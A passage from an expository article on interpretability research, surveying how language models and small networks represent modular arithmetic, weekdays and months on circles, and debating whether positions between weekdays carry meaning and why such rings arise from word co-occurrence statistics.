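One circle separates neighbouring answers badly. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. They also traced the identity through the weights and activations. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a picture of a circle.

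The identity requires the network to multiply a value from one token by a value from another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks with the same kind of circle avoid this multiplication. They called the rotation method the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza". A pizza network averages its two input vectors, and its answer depends on which slice of the circle the average falls in. On a twelve-hour clock, the average of 8 (240 degrees) and 6 (180 degrees) points to 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because 1 and 7 average to the centre and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A pizza network trained on addition modulo 59 got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

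Finding a circle therefore doesn't show which procedure uses it. After the researchers isolated a single circle in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these different solutions share a single, more abstract algorithm.

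Labelling the inputs the wrong way can also make a circle hard to see. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a small transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, a task that earlier work had assumed needed a messier method. The network first converts each number to its discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number. Multiplying numbers means adding these exponents, so after relabelling, the problem is ordinary modular addition.

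Engels and colleagues suspected that large language models might also use the clock or pizza algorithm. They had found a circle for the answer, in addition to the one for the input day, at the last token of the prompt in layer 25 of Mistral. They could see it only after subtracting everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the duration alone. Their patching experiments indicated that the feed-forward blocks at that token, at around layers 20 to 25, calculate the answer, but they did not work out how.

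### Six months after August, by way of 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does this step by adding numbers rather than by rotating around the month circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours in much the same way.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't find the answer by rotating around the month circle. Feucht and colleagues asked about durations of up to 24 months. The model was always right when the month's number plus the duration was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a later year. Rotation would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" alike, because a circle has no end of the year. Questions that pass December tend to involve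 longer durations, which might be harder for other reasons, but even for durations of twelve months or less, the model answered only about two-thirds of them correctly.

**Where the inputs meet.** To locate the calculation, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which small subspace of an activation carries a given quantity. They ran the model on two prompts and replaced part of one activation, h₁, with the same part of the other, h₂:

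h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one, and training adjusts them until the patch has the effect a hypothesis predicts. For example, if R is meant to capture the starting month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", because October replaces April and the duration is still two months. Because training can overfit a subspace, the researchers tested it on pairs of prompts that they had left out of training.

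Patches for the starting point and the duration worked 93 to 99% of the time across months, weekdays and hours when applied at the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate of patches for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patches for the answer began to work, succeeding 85% of the time for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The block evidently combines the starting point and the duration. The same happened with plain sums such as "6+8=", although the two inputs were harder to separate before the block (patches for them worked 62% and 64% of the time).

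If the block combined them by rotating around the circle of months or weekdays, that circle should appear at the last token of layer 18. Circular probes found a circle at the input month or day token throughout the model, but could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This absence is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the probes used only the top five PCA directions, and the answer circle that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral didn't show up in the top PCA directions either. The swaps between calendar questions and plain sums are a more direct test.

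If the model represents "six months after August" as the number 14 at this stage, it should make no difference whether the 14 comes from a calendar question or a sum. Feucht and colleagues first tested this by patching activations from "6+8=" into month questions, using the subspaces they had found for both tasks. The model then tended to answer "February", whatever the month question had been. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months they did so about as often as the model answers normal questions correctly.

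The researchers then patched in the other direction, from month questions into sums. When they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model completed the sum with "14". These patches produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Calendar sums never reach the hundreds, so the model may leave that digit unspecified. The patches never made the model output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position on the month circle.

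This also helps to explain some of the model's errors, such as its wrong answer to "twenty months after October". The model had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. When the researchers patched from questions it had answered wrongly, the correct sum (30 for the October question) appeared 63% of the time.

The weekday results are harder to interpret because weekdays have no standard numbering. The patches made most sense with Monday numbered as 5, but a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday numbered as 0. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

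### Circles for numbers

The model also represents the sum on circles, but these circles represent numbers rather than weekdays or months. A Fourier feature with period T places a number n at the angle 2πn/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and found clear features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system. The number 14 is at position 0 on the circle of period 2, and at position 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. These three circles determine only the last digit, so the model also needs one of the longer periods to distinguish 14 (February) from 4 (April). Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already proposed that three mid-sized models add ordinary numbers by a clock method on a helix.

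With the same probes, the researchers found base-10 circles in the calendar questions at layer 18. To check that the model uses them, they changed the position on each circle to match a different sum. "Four months after March" normally produces a sum of 7, so after an edit to 6 the model should answer "June" instead of "July". On average this worked, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius, which suggests that other parts of the activation also influence the answer. The edit also worked well on some prompts, such as "seven months after January", but largely failed on others, such as "three months after January". Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

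A later experiment helps show what is missing. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on durations of up to 95 months, and it answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the base-10 circles for the starting month and the duration closer to their ideal shape. This training did not reward correct answers, yet accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% reached by training on the answers. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. Training on the circles must therefore have improved something outside the planes that the probes measure.

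**The 28 neurons.** Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons in the layer 18 feed-forward block that write the sum. Each neuron writes along a fixed vector, and they measured the share of that vector's length that remains when it is projected onto the subspace for the answer to plain sums. They kept the 28 neurons with a share above 0.4, a cut-off they chose by eye. These make up about 0.2% of the block. The table gives the model's accuracy with these neurons set to zero, and with all the block's other neurons set to zero instead. The calendar figures cover durations of up to one full cycle.

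| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons matter for all four tasks. But without them the model still did much better than guessing, so they can't be the only way it gets an answer.

The 28 neurons are grouped by period. Within a group, each neuron writes a vector into the plane of its circle, and the vectors add up to one that points to the sum. In the two-neuron group for period 2, one neuron responds to odd sums and the other to even ones. When the researchers removed just these two, some probability shifted from the correct month to the months on either side. The pair's role resembles that of the extra frequencies in the small networks, which lower the scores of neighbouring answers.

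Each neuron in this type of block multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the duration. The clock identity also requires multiplying values from the two inputs, so Llama may well do something like clock arithmetic on its number circles. However, Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons follow that formula exactly.

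### How the two findings fit together

Engels and colleagues edited the circle in early layers, at the token for the day or month. Their experiments show that the circle carries the input, but they can't distinguish rotation from addition, because any method that starts by reading the day from the circle would respond to the edit in the same way. If the edit changes the angle from Monday to Thursday, a model that rotates will start from Thursday, and a model that adds numbers will look up Thursday's number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition happens later and at a different token, in a representation that months and weekdays share with ordinary numbers. The circle for the answer appears later still, once the model has begun converting the sum into a month or day.

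The answer circle in layer 25 of Mistral could have arisen in the same way, but this is a guess because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution against assuming that others use the same mechanism. Haim and McNamee found that in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, edits to the input are effective in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer in the last third. But a model that computed the answer by rotation could show the same pattern. It is also unknown how Llama converts 14 to February, or whether it answers questions such as "four months before July" by subtraction.

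So an analyst trying to describe a network's goals could find the month circle, show that editing it changes the answer, and still be wrong about what the model does with it. The right features to describe can also change from one layer to the next. If the analyst monitored the last token for the position of "February" on the month circle, they would see little at layer 18, even though the model had already computed 14.

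## Whether positions between the weekdays mean anything

When researchers edit the weekday circle to change a model's answer, they usually move the activation to another day's exact position. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might mean midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is. It might also mean nothing, if the model has only seven states that happen to sit in a ring and researchers drew the circle through them. Olah suggested that meaning in the positions between days would indicate a true multidimensional feature, and two groups published conflicting evidence in 2026 on whether such meaning exists.

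### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent corners. They ran Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" to test whether activations could fall between the corners. They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where the seven days vary most. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

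We would expect this if the circle represented time continuously. But the plot shows only movement within the weekday plane, so the phrases may have moved the activations much further in some other direction. The researchers also didn't test whether these small shifts affected anything the model did afterward.

### Curves through activations and outputs

The strongest evidence for a continuous ring comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?". For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and the model's probabilities for the next token.

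They reduced the activations to 64 PCA dimensions and averaged those of all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the seven points. They did the same for the outputs, treating each as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure the distance between two outputs p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

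d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

Here √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities in p. If one output has all its probability on Monday and another has all of it on a different day, the distance between them is 1, whether that day is Tuesday or Thursday. The outputs still form a ring, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours.

The researchers then checked whether distances along the activation curve match distances along the output curve. For weekdays the correlation was 0.99, but it fell to 0.89 when they measured the activation distances in a straight line. The difference was larger for months (0.89 along the curve, 0.53 in a straight line), letters of the alphabet (0.999 and 0.71) and people's ages (0.999 and 0.36).

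These correlations provide little evidence about the positions between days. If two rings pass through the same seven days in the same order, with roughly even spacing, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart on both, and the distances between days will correlate strongly. The weekday comparison did include points between the days, but they came from the fitted curves, not from anything the model produced.

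### Steering along a line or along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues next compared two ways of steering from one day to another. Linear steering moves the activation in a straight line from h₀ to h₁:

π(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering moves it along the fitted curve:

π(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the two days' positions along the curve, s turns a position into an activation, and t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the days lie on a flat circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre. The midpoint along the curve is (0.22, 0.97), on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

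The researchers tried 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single day.

A flat circle would not explain these jumps. The point (0.05, 0.22) lies in the same direction from the centre as (0.22, 0.97), so if the model's output depended only on the angle, it would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the straight path, but with less confidence. The jumps suggest that the days also differ in dimensions outside the plane, and that the straight line misses Tuesday and Wednesday in those dimensions.

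To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues defined an "energy" for each path, which adds up how far the outputs stray from the output curve. The distance from an output p to the nearest point q on the curve is

−log(√p₁√q₁ + √p₂√q₂ + ...)

An even split between Monday and Tuesday should be close to the curve, but an even split between Monday and Thursday is not. If the curve passes through near-certain outputs for each day, the point nearest the Monday–Thursday split puts all the probability on Monday or all of it on Thursday, at a distance of −log √0.5, or about 0.35. For weekdays, the average energy was 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering. Across the four tasks, manifold steering reduced the energy by an average factor of 2.8.

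The researchers interpret low energy as natural behaviour, but they measure energy against an output curve that is a spline through seven average outputs. A path therefore has low energy if it goes from each day to its neighbour, whether or not the model ever produces the mixtures in between without steering. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a follow-up, learns the activation curve from data instead of fitting a spline, but it has the same limitation because it measures energy against the same kind of output curve.

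The comparison between the two methods is also slightly uneven, because manifold steering replaces only the 64 PCA dimensions of the prompt's activation, while linear steering replaces the whole activation. This should hardly matter for weekdays, because 49 prompts can differ from their average in at most 48 dimensions. It could matter for ages, which had 909 prompts.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match, it scored 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight line. This is good evidence that the curve describes how layer 28 controls the output, but weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the researchers chose the in-between outputs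 themselves.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

Two further experiments went beyond single curves in language models. In one, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 points of a five-by-five grid, and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. Earlier work had shown that a model given a long enough walk arranges its activations to match the grid. They fitted a curved sheet to those activations. Moving along the sheet changed the row without changing the column, or the other way round, while moving in a straight line again produced jumps. But the grid has only 25 positions, so, as with the weekdays, there may be nothing to represent between two neighbouring words.

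The other experiment used Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. The car's position is continuous, and the collected activations covered the whole range of positions. When the researchers steered along the curve these activations form, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes "voids" in the activation space that the network can't handle. It adds that some straight paths cross the activation for a different position, and the car then appears there.

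The correlation between distances along the two curves was 0.99 here too, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. The high correlation is partly a result of the method, because the "output" was a set of probabilities computed from the activation's distance to the average activation at each position. The frames are better evidence, and they make Mountain Car the paper's clearest example of a curve whose intermediate points mean something.

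### Steering at layer 2

Even Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, describes the weekdays as "seven clusters" arranged in a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that there are only clusters. They call the idea that every point on a fitted curve has a meaning the "continuous manifold assumption". They tested it on the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and repeated some of the tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

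The main change was to steer at layer 2, so that nearly the whole network could respond to the new position. At layer 28, only a few layers remain to turn the activation into next-token scores. If the scores for "Monday" and "Tuesday" depend almost directly on the activation, moving it from one day's position to the other's will shift the probability gradually from the first day to the second, whether or not the model ever uses the points in between.

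Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted the same kind of spline through the seven average activations at the weekday token. They then moved each activation around the curve in equal steps, by adding the difference between the target point and the average for the sentence's own day, and measured the response at the full stop. The response changed little with each step near a weekday but a lot with each step between weekdays, and this unevenness grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

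The researchers chose these sentences because a question about weekdays forces the model to name one of seven days, which could itself create steps. At the full stop, weekday names had only about 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. When they excluded weekday names from the output, the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

The two groups also differed in what they steered. One steered the answer, which layer 28 represents at the last token of the question, and the other steered the day in the question, which layer 2 represents at the weekday token. Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the arithmetic questions and found steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth response at the answer position in layer 28. Both findings therefore occur on the same prompts. But the experiment could not test the answer position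 at layer 2, because the model has not computed an answer by then, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of what is represented.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model is at each point in and around the ring. They computed the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. Its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures the overall sensitivity. The norm has seven low points, one at each day, and the low regions extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

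The reasoning relies on earlier work about activation plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such regions, with sharp boundaries between them, and reported that they become clearer with more training and in larger models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations*, a 2024 study of GPT-2, found that artificial activations built from dictionary entries lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, which is a reason to treat plateaus as a sign of normal activations. So if the model is less sensitive at the days than between them, the points in between probably aren't activations it normally produces.

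The size of the difference depends heavily on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was at positions between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
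| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The large numbers are for movement along the ring. They mostly reflect the staircase, because a model whose output changes quickly between days is sensitive to movement there. The other rows give evidence of abnormal gaps that is more independent of the staircase, but they show differences of only 9 to 39% in Llama and Mistral and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

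Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign of a normal activation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that real activations resist small changes much better in some directions than in others. On one measure, the most responsive directions they tried were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The direction "along the ring" changes around the ring, so part of the contrast in that row could come from the direction rather than the location.

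Depth also matters. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from one to the other. The plateaus were flatter and the boundary sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. When they froze the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, the plateaus disappeared. This helps explain why steering at layer 28 looks smooth, but it also weakens the argument based on steps at layer 2. Plateaus can appear between many ordinary pairs of texts, so seven plateaus may reflect how deep networks treat any seven distinct tokens. But some pairs had no plateau, so steps are not inevitable. A test on a continuous concept at the same depth would help, but Gupta and colleagues leave that to future work.

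### Time of day

If positions between the weekdays have a meaning, some text should produce activations there. The obvious candidate for that meaning is time of day. If the ring represented the week continuously, with each day centred on noon, midnight would fall halfway between two days, about 26 degrees from each.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock times and all seven days. The model clearly represented the time at the weekday token, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, they found the same kind of shift as Engels and colleagues, with early times moving a day towards the previous one and late times moving it towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time,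 such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

They then tested whether the model uses the small shift when it predicts the hour that follows "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in the off-ring direction that separates late from early moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on how low sensitivity is interpreted. Llama represents and uses the time of day, but not as a position on the weekday ring.

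### Uncertainty about the day

The positions between weekdays might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Manifold steering seems to support this, since steering to the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday makes the model split its probability between them. To see where the model's own activations fall in such cases, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance between the two days and recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

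As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards, rather than moving along the arc towards the other day. When the sentence favoured the other day, most were on that day's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. This fits Olah's scaling rule, under which a shorter vector in the same direction means a weaker presence of the same thing. Averaging over all the evenly balanced sentences would have been misleading, because the mean of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster lies near Tuesday even if no single activation does.

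A flight that leaves on both days doesn't really involve uncertainty, but the same pattern appeared with five other kinds of wording, including "Perhaps X, perhaps Y" and stated percentages. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. This matters because the continuous reading is about the gap between neighbouring days.

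Wurgaft and colleagues had already seen uncertainty appear in a separate dimension. When they asked a larger Llama model about longer durations, which made its answers less certain, the activations formed separate circles stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around three of these circles still produced the days in order, and the outputs were less certain on the circles for longer durations. The shape differs from the spokes, but in both cases the model's confidence can change while the day's position around the ring stays the same.

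### Ordinary text moves the whole ring

Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, fitted the weekday plane on a third of them, and examined the rest. At first, the gaps between days seemed well populated. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart.

This scatter could arise in two ways. The context might rotate a day towards its neighbour, which would make the positions between days meaningful, or it might shift all seven days together. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the context adds (−0.2, 0.4) to every weekday. Monday moves to (0.8, 0.4), which is at an angle of 27 degrees and looks about halfway to Tuesday. But Tuesday has moved by the same amount, so the whole ring has shifted without changing shape.

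To separate the two, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, giving seven activations with the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each activation, which removes any shift the days share. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The clusters lined up without any rotation, so context mostly shifts the ring rather than rotating it. Reading a weekday from its angle around a fixed centre therefore requires correcting for context first.

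These excerpts all end in the name of a day, so the sample excludes text that refers to an in-between time without naming a day. The dictionary search in Mistral did find a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, so at least one concept can lie between two days. But the weekend includes both days, and its position may only reflect what it shares with each.

### Concepts with values in between

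The evidence favours seven states over a continuous ring, at least in Llama. The tests of time and uncertainty are the strongest evidence, and the sensitivity map adds a little. No reply seems to have been published by early December 2026, although Gupta and colleagues thank Engels, Michaud and Fel, a senior author of the steering paper, for comments on their draft. Manifold steering still has a use, because following the curve at layer 28 moves the output through the days in order, which following a straight line does not.

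The result does not extend to every curve. Weekdays have only seven values, so a model gains little by learning anything between them. Colour and temperature have intermediate values, and Goodfire's overview cites several studies in which image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. The Mountain Car network also handled intermediate positions well.

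If the weekdays are seven separate states, an analyst can record how much a network favours each day with seven numbers. For a continuous colour surface, the analyst would need a rule that assigns a value to every point, and would have to check that the network uses the points between the measured colours.

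## Why networks form circles and curves

If Llama has seven separate weekday states, and adds in base 10 to find the month six months after August, it has no obvious need to arrange weekdays or months in a ring. The ring most likely comes from the text the model learned from. Writers mention January near February more often than near July, and a network that learns which words occur together can end up with the months in a circle without using that circle in its calculations.

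### From word pairs to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out for word embedding models such as word2vec. These simple models give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other (within 16 words, in this work), and let P_i and P_j measure how common each word is. Training then roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match the table

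M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 if they occur together three times as often as that.

If each entry in the 12 rows and columns for the months depends only on the interval between the two months, then January and March have the same entry as November and January. This 12-by-12 block is circulant, meaning that each row is a copy of the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. For example, the entry could be 1 for a month with itself and halve with each month of separation, so that c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.25 and so on, down to c₆ = 1/64.

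To turn the table into positions, we need its eigenvectors, the lists of 12 numbers that the matrix only rescales. Give month i the angle θ_i = 30i degrees, and try the wave cos(kθ_i), which completes k full cycles a year. When the matrix multiplies this wave, the two months at a distance d on either side of month i together contribute

c_d [cos(k(θ_i + 30d)) + cos(k(θ_i − 30d))] = 2c_d cos(30kd) cos(kθ_i)

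Every contribution is a multiple of cos(kθ_i), so the matrix returns the same wave, multiplied by the eigenvalue

λ_k = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(30k) + 2c₂ cos(60k) + ... + 2c₅ cos(150k) + c₆ cos(180k)

The wave sin(kθ_i) has the same eigenvalue. To reproduce the table as dot products, each month takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. For k = 1, this places month i at

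√(λ₁/6) × (cos θ_i, sin θ_i),

which is a circle with the months in calendar order. It is round rather than oval because the cosine and the sine have equal eigenvalues. The table shows all the waves in the example except k = 0, which is the same for every month and so only moves the centre.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
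| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

A PCA plot of the top two directions therefore shows the circle. The k = 2 waves complete two cycles a year, so they put January and July in the same place. Plotting one of them on a third axis bends the circle up and down twice into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues call a "calendar Pringle". In the example, the k = 2 waves form a second circle with 70% of the radius of the first, though a slower decline in co-occurrence would make the first circle more dominant.

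The calendar order depends on that decline. If writers mentioned each month most often with the month half a year away, the matrix would still be circulant, but a different pair of waves could come first.

### Why years form an arch

The years from 1700 to 2020 also have a table in which entries depend mostly on the interval between two years, but this table doesn't wrap round, because 2020 is not next to 1700. Its eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range, and the sines and cosines no longer share eigenvalues. The slowest wave rises from one end of the timeline to the other and the next has a single hump in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch.

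Statisticians knew this pattern long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed, reduced the influence of large differences, and plotted the members with a close relative of PCA. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. For an idealised party whose members are evenly spaced along a line, with x running from 0 to 1, they derived the approximate coordinates

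sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

before scaling. Five evenly spaced members would be at (−0.97, −1.00), (−0.79, −0.03), (0, 1), (0.79, −0.03) and (0.97, −1.00), which is an arch. Nobody in Congress computes anything with this arch. It appears because the members have an order and because the measure of similarity is informative only for members who vote alike. Ecologists find the same horseshoe when they compare species along a slope.

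PCA only rotates and projects, so it can't bend a straight line of activations. If activations form an arch in a PCA plot, they really do lie on a curve. But almost any ordered set in which similarity fades with distance produces such a curve, so the arch reveals little beyond the order. Dyer and Kording (2023) similarly warn neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that methods like PCA pick out particular statistical features of the data, and that the most intuitive reading of the result can be wrong.

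### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on embeddings of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. The month table was close to circulant, and its values fell roughly exponentially as the interval between months grew. The embeddings formed the predicted circle for months and the predicted arch for years, including the finer waves. However, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, and the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years don't fit the pattern. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

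Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes in its internal activations. This suggests that simple pair statistics still shape activations in larger models, but the evidence is weaker because the theorem covers only word embeddings and the comparison is mostly visual. In the language model, context also reduced the "May" problem. Given single month names, the model kept "May" out of place at every layer, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers.

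Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 language models and found that a change of context moves each word in its own direction. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance in these movements. They also report that co-occurrence statistics can't fully explain the arrangement of concepts that the models share. They sampled words from across the vocabulary, so their findings don't contradict the account of months, but they limit how far it can be extended.

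Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from how often months appear with each other. They set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them even came close to the erased values.

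The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g peaks at zero. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two depend only on the interval between their favourite times. The whole seasonal vocabulary then forms one large circulant table. Its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the erasure hardly moves the leading waves. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

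The researchers describe the main test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the table instead. Deleting the sentences would also have removed some of the pairings between months and seasonal words. They also didn't retrain a language model, so the test shows that the circle is robust in word embeddings and only suggests the same for Gemma. The result also depends on limiting the number of dimensions, because with as many dimensions as words, the dot products would reproduce the zeros in the edited table.

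### When interference helps

Superposition is a related explanation. The models in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly stored unrelated features, for which any overlap between directions is noise. The paper reported that when two features were correlated, the models tended to represent them in perpendicular directions, or in neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions, and sometimes merged them in a way that somewhat resembled PCA.

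Prieto and colleagues studied richer correlations by training an autoencoder on lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. The network squeezes 10,000 yes-or-no entries into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstructs them:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here f is the list of words, each column of W is a word's direction, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, the network gives them overlapping directions, and "December" then helps reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder could recover them with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

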